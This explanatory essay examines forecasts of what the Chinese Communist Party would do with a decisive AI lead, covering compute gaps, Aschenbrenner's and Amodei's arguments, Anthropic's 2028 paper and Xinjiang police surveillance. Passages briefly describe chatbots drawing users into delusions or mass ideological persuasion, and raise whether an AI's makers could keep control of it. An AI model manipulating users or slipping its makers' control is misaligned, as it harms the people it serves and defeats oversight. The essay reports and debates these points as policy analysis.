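# Predictions of How the Chinese Communist Party Would Use a Decisive AI Advantage

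## What is being predicted, and what counts as a decisive AI advantage?

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled mainland China since 1949 and lets no other party compete for power. Politicians, AI executives and researchers, most of them American, have tried to predict what it would do with a decisive AI advantage, meaning a lead in artificial intelligence so large that other countries could not resist it. One camp expects the Party to tighten its control over Chinese society and then dominate other countries. Another expects it to secure its own rule, press a short list of territorial claims and otherwise leave the world alone.

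The forecast matters because a common argument for keeping America ahead depends on it. Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it may put AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

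Anyone deciding whether to slow AI development has to weigh the accidents a slowdown might prevent against the risk of Chinese dominance. That risk depends on how much more likely a slowdown makes Chinese dominance, and how much worse Chinese dominance would be than what would happen otherwise. Analysts can estimate the first by counting chips and comparing models. Estimating the second requires predicting how the Party would behave. If Chinese dominance would not be much worse, the case for racing is much weaker.

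### The Party, the state and the AI companies

The Party has about 100 million members, but power is concentrated in a seven-man Politburo Standing Committee and in the general secretary, Xi Jinping, who has led the Party since 2012. The Party stands above the state. Its committees sit inside ministries, courts, universities and state companies, and it picks or approves the people who run them. In a province, the Party secretary outranks the governor. Judges answer to Party committees, so nobody can take the Party before an independent court. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party and takes its orders from a Central Military Commission that Xi also chairs. If the leadership gained control of a decisive AI system, no legislature, court or general staff would have the authority to refuse the leadership's orders.

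Private AI companies have more independence. Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business, describes Chinese labs in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* as rivals fighting each other to survive. By his account, the DeepSeek lab's advances surprised Beijing as much as Washington in January 2025, and companies such as Alibaba give their models away for commercial reasons, such as selling cloud services. He adds that the state can still redirect these firms when it sees a critical national interest. It reviews models before their public release, requires companies to seek approval to buy the Nvidia chips that Washington does allow, and has pushed leading labs to tune their models for Chinese chips. Companies must also let Party branches operate inside them, and a 2017 statute obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese company might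 well build a decisive system without the Party's direction, but it is hard to see how it would stop the Party from taking control of it.

### What makes a lead decisive

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI large enough that its holder could impose its will on other states and they could not effectively resist. Strategists usually call this a "decisive strategic advantage". Graylin, who doubts that such an advantage exists, describes it as a durable, possibly permanent lead that reshapes the global balance of power. His description emphasizes how long the lead lasts, but for other states the test is whether they can refuse the leader's demands. A three-month lead could be enough if the leader used it to disable a rival's forces, while even a ten-year lead would not be if the technology didn't help win wars.

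Near parity means that Chinese and American systems are at most a few months apart, so neither side can dictate to the other. A modest lead falls between near parity and a decisive advantage: one country has better models, or runs many more of them, and so grows richer, spies better and bargains harder, but its rival can still retaliate. People who talk about "winning the AI race" tend to overlook this possibility. Bauschard asks which capabilities the leader is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal edge in a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) turns into military domination.

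### Could anyone get one?

The argument for this begins with AI that does AI research. A company whose models can write code and run experiments can put thousands of copies to work on the next model. That model is then better at research, so a small early lead compounds. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) estimates how much computing power matters. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because research does not divide neatly among parallel workers, Parrack estimates that this gives the American lab about 1.9 times the research speed at equal capability, close to the square root of 3.5.

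Deployment scales more directly with compute. Parrack estimates that the United States as a whole has nine times China's compute, and can therefore run roughly nine times as many AI workers. Count China's total compute as one unit. If China put half of it into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left against China's 0.5, or seventeen times as much AI at work in the economy and the armed forces. China would gain the same kind of advantage if the ratio were reversed.

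How large an AI advantage could become depends on how far the technology advances. Many leaders of frontier labs believe that models will keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add data and computing power. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if they are right, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could arrive within three to five years and transform geopolitics. He notes that other researchers are more sceptical.

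A state with a decisive AI advantage would gain power over other states through weapons and hacking. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, analysts at the research organisation RAND, have warned of the "sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons". In the extreme case, an AI could make a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker by finding every missile and submarine a rival owns or by seizing the rival's command networks.

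The political scientist James Fearon thinks this very unlikely. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. To escape that danger, the attacker would need a huge number of things to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks or choosing its moves at random. If the attacker's missile defence became perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities ahead of time. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories to build it and an army trained to use it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's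 leaders.

His argument applies to countries with nuclear weapons, such as the United States, Russia and India, but not to Taiwan, Vietnam, Japan or the Philippines. A Chinese advantage might therefore be decisive against most of China's neighbours even if the United States could still reject demands on its own territory. Much would then depend on whether the United States kept its promises to its allies. Even a sound deterrent helps little if leaders stop believing in it. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a government which thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

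Graylin has a different objection to the idea. He argues that AI development has no finish line and that rivals copy each other's advances, as happened when America's nuclear monopoly ended after four years. In spring 2026 he estimated that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models had fallen to two to three months, from an earlier 12 to 14, even though Washington had kept tightening export controls. Chinese labs caught up partly by using American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what these labs achieve with domestic chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Parrack thinks theft of American models or algorithms could erase much or all of the lead overnight.

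However, copying can only help a follower catch up with the leader, not overtake it, and it works only while the leader's advances leak out. Chinese labs now publish many of their models because they are challengers looking for customers, but nothing obliges them to continue if they take the lead.

Graylin's other objection is that militaries adopt AI slowly. Getting a model through security accreditation for the American military can take more than a year, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. By the time a military can use a breakthrough, its rival may have it too. But Graylin also says that Chinese government agencies face far shorter delays, so this objection is a better reason to doubt an American advantage than a Chinese one.

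Even the nuclear precedent has two sides. It is evidence that a monopoly can end quickly, and also that a state can hold one for four years without using it to subdue its main rival. What the holder wants matters as well as what it has. (If the AI were strong enough to sweep every other source of power aside, there would be the further question, which Bauschard puts to the Americans, of why its makers should expect to control it. The Party would face it too.)

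### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American models lead, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. American labs may have had private models at those levels sooner, so the true lag could be longer.

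Other measures give different figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models in general, Chinese or not, about four months behind closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for hacking ability, estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this has broadly held since. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, spoke of about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang says six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The smallest figure comes from Chinese state media. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3 percent, compared with about 8 percent on Raschka's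 index.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Wang puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack puts it at nine times. Washington is also tightening chip controls and cracking down on distillation, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind.

Chinese and American models are somewhere between near parity and a modest American lead, and nobody has a decisive advantage. A forecast of what the Party would do with one therefore assumes both that such an advantage is possible and that China gets it. Parrack discusses several ways in which America's position could erode. China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might fail during an American slowdown, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. None of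 these looks close at present. But the lead in chips and models changes faster than the character of a ruling party, so what the Party wants will still matter when this year's rankings are out of date.

### Four predictions that often travel as one

Warnings about what happens "if China wins" tend to conflate several outcomes. Critics of the race argument have distinguished three: China takes control of other governments, China's wealth and prestige spread its model, or China makes its own regime impossible to overthrow. A fourth possibility is that China settles its territorial claims by force but goes no further.

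In a hypothetical example of the first prediction, Chinese AI systems have infiltrated Australia's power grid, banks and military networks. Beijing orders Canberra to close the American bases, dismiss two ministers and hand over certain exiles. The Australian government stays in office and obeys. Most people seem to mean this by losing the race, but it is the prediction for which critics find the least support in China's past dealings with distant countries.

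The second case requires no threats. A government in Africa or South-East Asia might buy Chinese AI for its schools, tax office and police because it is cheap and works well, send its officials to China for training, and come to think that one-party rule gets results. Some of the groundwork exists. Graylin counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and says that Chinese open models are becoming the default base for national AI projects in poorer countries. But downloads are a poor measure of political admiration, because a government can use Qwen and still hold elections.

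The third prediction is lock-in within China, meaning that nobody inside or outside the country could change the regime or its values. Every dictatorship has had to worry that its officers might refuse orders. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, though other commanders obeyed. If software could read every message, identify the organisers of a strike before their first meeting, and send machines to detain them, the Party would not need officers who might refuse. Lock-in against outside pressure bothers Americans who would like to be able to remove the Party one day, though China's nuclear weapons are already an obstacle to that.

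In the fourth scenario, China blinds Taiwan's radars, lands an army, and takes the reefs and islands it disputes with its other neighbours. Then it offers everyone else trade on the usual terms. This would be a catastrophe for Taiwan's 23 million people, and because the island makes most of the world's most advanced chips, the effects would reach far beyond it. Even so, this outcome is very different from one in which the Australian government takes orders from Beijing.

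The predictions need different amounts of AI, and different evidence bears on them.

| Prediction | Lead it needs | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of other governments | Decisive | Past attempts to choose, remove or dictate to foreign governments | Restraint towards weak states that could not have resisted |
| Spread of the Chinese model | Near parity is enough | Buyers of Chinese systems adopt Chinese methods of rule | Buyers take the technology and keep their own politics |
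| A regime nobody can remove | Power over its own citizens, with no lead over other states | AI already helps officials stop dissent before it spreads | Systems that fail, or that officials neglect |
| Territory by force, then a halt | Local military superiority | Claims that stay fixed for decades, and border settlements that last | A list of claims that grows as China gets stronger |

The outcomes can also combine. The milder of the two overall forecasts is roughly the third prediction plus the fourth, and the darker one adds the first. Surveillance in Chinese cities is therefore strong evidence for the third prediction but, by itself, only weak evidence for the first. Similarly, a peaceful record in Africa would not be evidence against repression within China.

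## What do those who fear Chinese AI dominance predict?

Those who fear Chinese AI dominance argue in detail that AI could make the Party impossible to overthrow and let it impose its will on other countries. They say much less about why the Party would want to impose its will abroad.

### Aschenbrenner's early version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential version of this prediction in 2024, in a chapter of *Situational Awareness* called "The Free World Must Prevail". He expects billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human, to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A country one to three years behind would then be about as helpless as Iraq was against the American-led coalition in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead.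 In a ground war that lasted 100 hours, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI began to improve itself quickly.

He expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would cross borders to sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. James Fearon's objection that nobody can rehearse such an attack applies to the whole plan.

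At home, a dictator with superintelligence would have robot police and soldiers that obeyed him perfectly, and AI systems that checked each citizen for disloyalty. Coups and revolts would no longer threaten him, and the Party could enforce its version of the truth permanently.

Aschenbrenner is unsure how the CCP would treat other countries. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," he writes, and he allows that it might behave responsibly and leave them alone. He doubts this, citing the Party's reverence for Mao, its camps for Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan. He also says that the Party wants a China-centred world order, and that anyone with this much power would find it hard not to use it.

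Most of that record concerns people whom the Party rules or claims to rule, so it is better evidence about China and Taiwan than about Brazil. The claim about temptation also applies to Washington, yet Aschenbrenner expects the United States to use a decisive lead mildly. He predicts that once it was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal in which America would stay out of Chinese affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He may be right that a democracy would show more restraint, but then his forecast depends on the character of the two governments and not just on the size of the lead.

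His own example illustrates this. In 1991 the coalition freed Kuwait and stopped, although little stood between it and Baghdad. In 2003 another American president used much the same military superiority to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

### Amodei's four tools

Amodei gives the most careful version in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. They represent powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks that if one country's military controlled this AI and other countries had nothing comparable, those countries could no more defend themselves than mice could against humans.

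He worries about four uses in particular. Millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI and all coordinated by a stronger one, could defeat any army, and could also follow every citizen around at home. AI surveillance could break into almost any computer, read the world's electronic communications and produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. (Amodei writes elsewhere in the essay that cyber-defence has some hope of keeping up with attack. He explains in a footnote that this hope disappears if the attacker has the world's most powerful AI.)

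He bases his prediction about propaganda on chatbots that have already drawn some users into delusions or romantic attachments. If an AI assistant had years of knowledge about its users, its owner might be able to use it to convert many of them, perhaps most, to any ideology. The remaining use is strategic advice. A "virtual Bismarck" would show a government how to get the most from its drones, surveillance and propaganda, and would devise methods that nobody has yet imagined.

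Some of these tools work less well abroad. The Party can put cameras in Chinese streets, require Chinese citizens to use certain apps and ban foreign chatbots. It has no such authority in Canada, where a Chinese assistant could influence people only if they kept choosing to use it. Drones and hacking work without the target's consent. The forecast of permanent rule at home can therefore rest on surveillance and propaganda, but the forecast of foreign domination rests mainly on weapons and hacking.

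### Why he puts the Party first

Amodei ranks possible abusers of AI by their access to the technology, the political power they start with and their history of repression. He puts the Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He then lists democracies that are competitive in AI, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies such as his own. He says that he has no hostility toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

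These criteria identify who has the clearest path to an AI tyranny at home, and the Party is a reasonable answer. They don't measure how a government treats other countries. Amodei extends the concern to the whole world by combining the danger that AI could make a dictatorship permanent with the danger that it could let one country overpower the rest. A dictatorship with the best AI might therefore become a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

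For this to happen, the Party would have to gain a decisive lead and hold it. It would then have to decide to subdue countries that posed no threat to it, and to take on the work of running their societies the way it runs China's. Amodei argues at length that a lead could be decisive and lasting, but says almost nothing about whether the Party would decide to use it this way. He does write near the start that he does not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He is warning of an outcome so bad that governments should work hard to prevent it even if it is improbable. That argument is enough to justify precautions with few downsides, but someone deciding whether to accept a higher risk of AI accidents in order to stay ahead also needs some idea of how likely the outcome is.

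Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the Party has no interest in coexistence and wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies and supply chains (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). His main evidence is the "dual circulation" strategy, which he describes as an attempt to free China from foreign inputs while making everyone else depend on Chinese products. He also cites Beijing's use of export licences for rare earths and magnets.

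Chhabra predicts that Beijing would use an AI lead to make other countries dependent on it and then exploit that dependence. Governments under such pressure would lose some freedom of action, but they would still govern. Chhabra recommends policies to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI", which few people would read as a plan for Washington to govern other countries.

### Three objections, and his answers

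Amodei considers the objection that nuclear weapons would deter a Chinese attack. He replies that powerful AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also call the defender's bluff, since a government might not start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones. Or the attacker might take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no obvious moment to retaliate.

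Blinding the satellites would matter most to a country that plans to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Submarines can wait out the attack and retaliate later, so the attacker would still have to find all of them at about the same time. Calling a bluff is more plausible, especially against America's allies. Nobody can be sure that Washington would risk losing Los Angeles over a drone attack on Manila, and strategists had the same worry about Berlin during the Cold War. A takeover so gradual that there was no obvious moment to retaliate would avoid deterrence completely. But it depends on mass persuasion, the least proven of the four tools, and on foreign governments not banning the app.

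In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he did not know whether nuclear deterrence would remain stable.

Another objection is that other countries would defend themselves with their own drones, better cyber-defence and some way of protecting people against propaganda. Amodei answers that these defences would need AI about as good as the attacker's. A country that fell behind might never catch up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He is probably right about drones and hacking, but some defences need no AI, such as counting paper ballots by hand or keeping Chinese companies out of a country's data centres.

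A Chinese lab that got ahead would also find it hard to stay there, because American labs have far more chips. This could change, but a runaway Chinese lead would probably require a large shift in computing power toward China as well as a breakthrough.

Amodei sounded less sure of a permanent lead when he talked to Patel. "The other side is always catching up," he said. He expected a critical moment or period when AI would give one country or coalition a large security advantage, followed by an open or tacit negotiation over the rules of the world after AI. He wanted democracies to negotiate from the stronger position.

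If China had the lead instead, Beijing would have more bargaining power. It would presumably demand Taiwan, an end to American arms sales and chip controls, and perhaps silence about its conduct at home. This would be a disaster for Taiwan and a grave defeat for the United States. But it would be much more limited than a global dictatorship, and by Amodei's own account of how leads work, it may be more likely.

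The last objection is that a balance of power would keep everyone safe. Amodei replies that the world could still divide into blocs like those in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. None could conquer the others, but each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to help them resist.

This is his most convincing answer, and the one that most weakens the case for racing. If the Party can entrench itself with AI that is only as good as America's, keeping America ahead won't stop it. Patel pointed out that even North Korea might stay in power with an AI much worse than everyone else's. To prevent lock-in, other countries would have to keep the Party from getting powerful AI at all, and Amodei doubts that anyone can do this for more than a few years. After that, he writes, China will make its own chips.

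An American lead would therefore protect Chinese citizens only if Washington used it to change how the Party governs. Parts of Amodei's essay lean toward this. He wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he suggests that a dominant democratic coalition could limit what autocracies do with AI. He also raises the stronger idea that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. When Patel pressed him, Amodei said he had been exploring that idea and did not necessarily endorse it. He said that countries expecting America to overthrow them would take destabilising steps now. He hoped instead for technology that weakens dictatorships, such as a personal AI that shields each citizen from surveillance, though he conceded that people once had similar hopes for social media and the internet.

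He also told Patel that parity could make war much more likely, because if nobody knew whose AI would win a fight, each side might think it had a 90 percent chance. But this danger exists between any two well-armed rivals, and would exist even if the Party wanted nothing beyond its own borders.

### Anthropic's bad scenario is a close race

In May 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, turned these fears into policy proposals in its paper *2028*, which contrasts two futures. In the one Anthropic favors, Washington tightens chip controls and curbs distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Washington leaves loopholes open.

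The paper's bad scenario describes near parity between China and America, or a modest American lead. Its heading describes the Chinese AI ecosystem as "neck-and-neck", and Chinese models in it are "only a few months behind" and slightly less capable than American ones. This is close to the actual position in late 2026. The introduction, however, gives the impression that the bad scenario is a Chinese victory, in which Chinese firms catch up with America and even overtake it, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models make automated repression possible at scale.

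What makes Anthropic's 2028 worse than 2026 is mainly how widely China uses its models:

- Chinese companies, officials and soldiers adopt AI so quickly that they get more out of slightly weaker models, and the balance of power shifts towards China.
- The army's hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and could disrupt it.
- Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across the world, especially in poorer countries. These run second-tier models on older chips, and they give Beijing "significant influence" over the markets that depend on them.

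Automated repression also belongs on the list, although Anthropic discusses it in the introduction and in a passage on the threat of authoritarian AI, where it argues that AI removes a dictator's dependence on human enforcers. The scenario includes no invasion or ultimatum, and no foreign government takes orders from Beijing. It resembles today's rivalry more than Amodei's war between humans and mice.

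Any prediction of what China would do with a real AI lead is an extrapolation. Repression inside China would change least, because the Party can police its own citizens without an AI lead. Hacking would probably change most. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the world's most important software, faster than engineers could patch them.

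Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. When the two countries are nearly equal in AI, each can break into the other's systems and retaliate. With a lasting lead, China might secure its own networks while keeping its access to everyone else's. Its data centres would also give it more power, because customers would have no equally good supplier to turn to. Those who make the darker forecast need to establish whether Beijing would use that position to spy, keep America out of a war over Taiwan or dictate policy to distant governments. A scenario in which China is still slightly behind can't help them establish this.

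Anthropic's paper is also in tension with its chief executive's fear of a permanent world dictatorship. The company dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas the company expects a continuing contest.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that it wants Washington to hold back. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would help it sell its own models. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats its safety warnings partly as advertising to investors. Chinese state media also prefer to attack Anthropic's commercial motives. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) replies to the May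 paper. After Amodei's September essay, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called his views "hostile" and "groundless". The Foreign Ministry called his views "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Other people who warn about China also have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essays came out. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The other side has commercial interests too. Nvidia, which calls the export controls misguided, would like to sell its chips to China. Anthropic has turned away some business by refusing, according to Chhabra's testimony,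 to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. These motives are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't determine whether the arguments are right.

### How quickly could China use a lead?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, checked some of these predictions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to the May paper in his newsletter ChinAI. He disputes Anthropic's statement that a government could field a new military AI capability in "weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that change most of an economy, and he finds that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through spectacular new weapons. He adds that Anthropic's evidence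 for "weeks" is a discussion of development cycles in the Ukraine war, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

Ding also thinks China is worse than the United States at adopting technology. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has giant providers such as Alibaba Cloud. In forthcoming research, he finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between its armed forces and civilian industry. If he is right, China would get less out of equally good models, the reverse of what Anthropic assumes.

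However, the cloud figure is an average over all businesses, so it may be a poor guide to the police and the army's hackers, who can expect money and attention from the leadership before ordinary businesses do. Graylin's report of short approval delays in Chinese government agencies is also evidence against generalizing from that figure.

The biggest weakness in Ding's argument is that AI might shorten the delays. He concedes that self-improving AI could differ from earlier technologies, but points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents. Ding asks readers to imagine a whole economy or army making such changes. That would take time, but if three people can hand over all their coding while spending a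 day a week on cleanup, the obstacle doesn't look like one that lasts for decades. A reader of the newsletter objected that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of massive improvement within a short time.

Anthropic reported in June that the length of software tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May. In one experiment, AI agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent. However, humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

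The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Fudan University quotes, objected that faster programming under human supervision differs from AI that improves itself. By September, though, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

Faster research does not automatically lead to faster adoption, and how much this matters depends on the tool. The army's hackers can run a better hacking model on computers they already have, without a new factory. Software that reads messages can be added directly to an existing surveillance system. But a billion drones need motors, batteries, assembly lines and officers who trust them in battle. The decades Ding expects adoption to take may be too long even for drones if robots build the factories, but his point that adoption lags behind research applies much better to drones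 than to hacking.

Slow adoption also gives rivals time to copy, as Graylin argued, so it weakens the prediction of military conquest more than the other predictions.

Beijing does not seem to be planning for such a conquest now. Transformer notes that the government's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Its priorities are economic growth and the problems of an ageing population. China's top planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the state has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power. All this makes it less likely that China will gain a decisive lead soon. It is weaker evidence about what the Party would do with such a lead, because its leaders might see AI differently if their engineers told them it could disarm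 the United States.

### Would repression spread?

Anthropic also fears that a Chinese lead would strengthen repression around the world. Ding agrees that AI surveillance is a real concern, but he calls it a "big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression in other countries. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who note that Americans once wrongly believed the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. They see no more reason to expect Chinese internet technology to make a government repressive if that government has not already taken that path.

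AI products are also hard to sort into Chinese and American ones. The American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It also used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 that had been further trained to remove the censorship, so a product built on a Chinese model does not necessarily follow the Party's rules.

This is a good reply to the idea that Chinese technology spreads Chinese politics by itself, but it is less reassuring about a world in which China has a decisive lead. Perplexity could choose among several suppliers, and it could retrain R1 because DeepSeek had published the model. A country that relied on closed Chinese systems and had no comparable alternative could do neither. Yoo and Mueller also leave out governments that are already repressive. Those governments don't need to be converted, and a cheap Chinese system that finds dissidents would be useful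 to them even if American models were still a few months ahead.

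## How does the Party use AI to control people now?

In Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, the police built a mass surveillance system and the authorities detained perhaps a million people. People who expect AI to make the Party's rule permanent usually point to this case, but the system contributed less to the detentions than many accounts imply. The detentions relied mostly on officials and police officers, and the software that helped them pick out suspects was crude.

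### How the police found suspects in Xinjiang

Xinjiang has about 26 million people. About 45 percent are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and 42 percent are Han Chinese, China's majority group. In 2014, after several deadly attacks, the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against what it called terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. The campaign became much harsher after Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet, took over as the region's Party secretary in 2016.

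The police in Xinjiang gather information in a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Outsiders know how it works mainly because Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officers used with it. For the organisation's report *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a Berlin security company took apart a version of the app from November 2017 and reconstructed many of its screens from the code.

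The platform combines data from machines with data that officials type in. The machines include cameras, some with facial recognition, and devices that log nearby phones and computers. The platform also receives data from checkpoints on roads and at the entrances to housing estates and schools, and from records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials add what they learn from home visits and street checks, such as a person's height, blood type, car, religious practice and contacts abroad. The platform files all of this under the person's national identity number.

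The platform then looks for unusual behaviour. Human Rights Watch found that much of this seemed to rely on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Using another person's phone, using a lot of electricity or staying abroad "too long" could also set off an alert. So could going "off-grid", when a phone, identity card or vehicle stopped leaving a trail. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", those who avoided their neighbours and seldom used the front door, and those who had given up their smartphones.

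An alert led to an "investigative mission", which the platform sent to an officer's phone with details such as the person's address and recent movements. The officer questioned the person or their relatives and might search their phone for any of 51 suspicious tools, including WhatsApp and software for getting around internet censorship. The officer then filled in a form and recorded whether the person needed further investigation.

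Some of the people the platform flagged ended up in camps. A woman Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said the authorities had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them that phones in the foreign country where he lived came with it installed, and she sent him the receipt to prove it. Shortly afterwards, they took him to a camp.

The app also recorded where officers were when they filed information, and their superiors could use it to assign them tasks and score their performance. Software was already helping the Party get obedience from its human officers in Xinjiang, while some forecasts of permanent Party rule assume that robots will replace officers who might refuse orders.

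Human Rights Watch could not examine the platform's central computers, which may have run more advanced analysis. It found a hint that the platform was not connected to police systems elsewhere in China. An officer looking for a missing person could choose "has left Xinjiang" from a menu, but presumably would not have needed to enter this if the systems were connected.

### How many people did the authorities detain?

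In spring 2017 the authorities began sending large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims to what they called Vocational Education and Training Centres. The most detailed evidence about one place comes from a hacker who broke into the police networks of two counties and gave tens of thousands of files to a researcher. Adrian Zenz (2022) reports in *The Xinjiang Police Files* that they include spreadsheets covering almost everyone in Konasheher county, about 286,000 people. In 2018 more than 12 percent of the county's minority adults were in a camp, a detention centre or a prison, a rate more than 64 times China's national imprisonment rate. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, puts the number detained at about 23,000.

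Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, which is not neutral about the Party. He checked the files against earlier leaks, satellite images and the data that cameras store with each photograph. The files include photographs of 2,884 detainees and of the inside of a police command centre. He accepts that somebody could plant forgeries to discredit research on Xinjiang, but thinks only the Chinese government could have produced so much material.

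Nobody outside the government has a count of detainees for the whole region. Researchers have estimated the number by telephoning local police officers, adding up food subsidies for the camps, and applying detention rates from leaked township spreadsheets to the rest of the region's population. In ChinaFile, Zenz says he estimated between several hundred thousand and one million in 2018, and between 900,000 and 1.8 million in 2019. Other estimates go as high as three million.

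His later range is 7.7 to 15.4 percent of adults from Turkic minorities, which implies there were about 11.7 million of these adults. If Konasheher's rate had applied to all of them, the total would have been about 1.4 million. But Konasheher is in the heavily Uyghur south, where the authorities saw the greatest danger, so its rate may be too high for the whole region.

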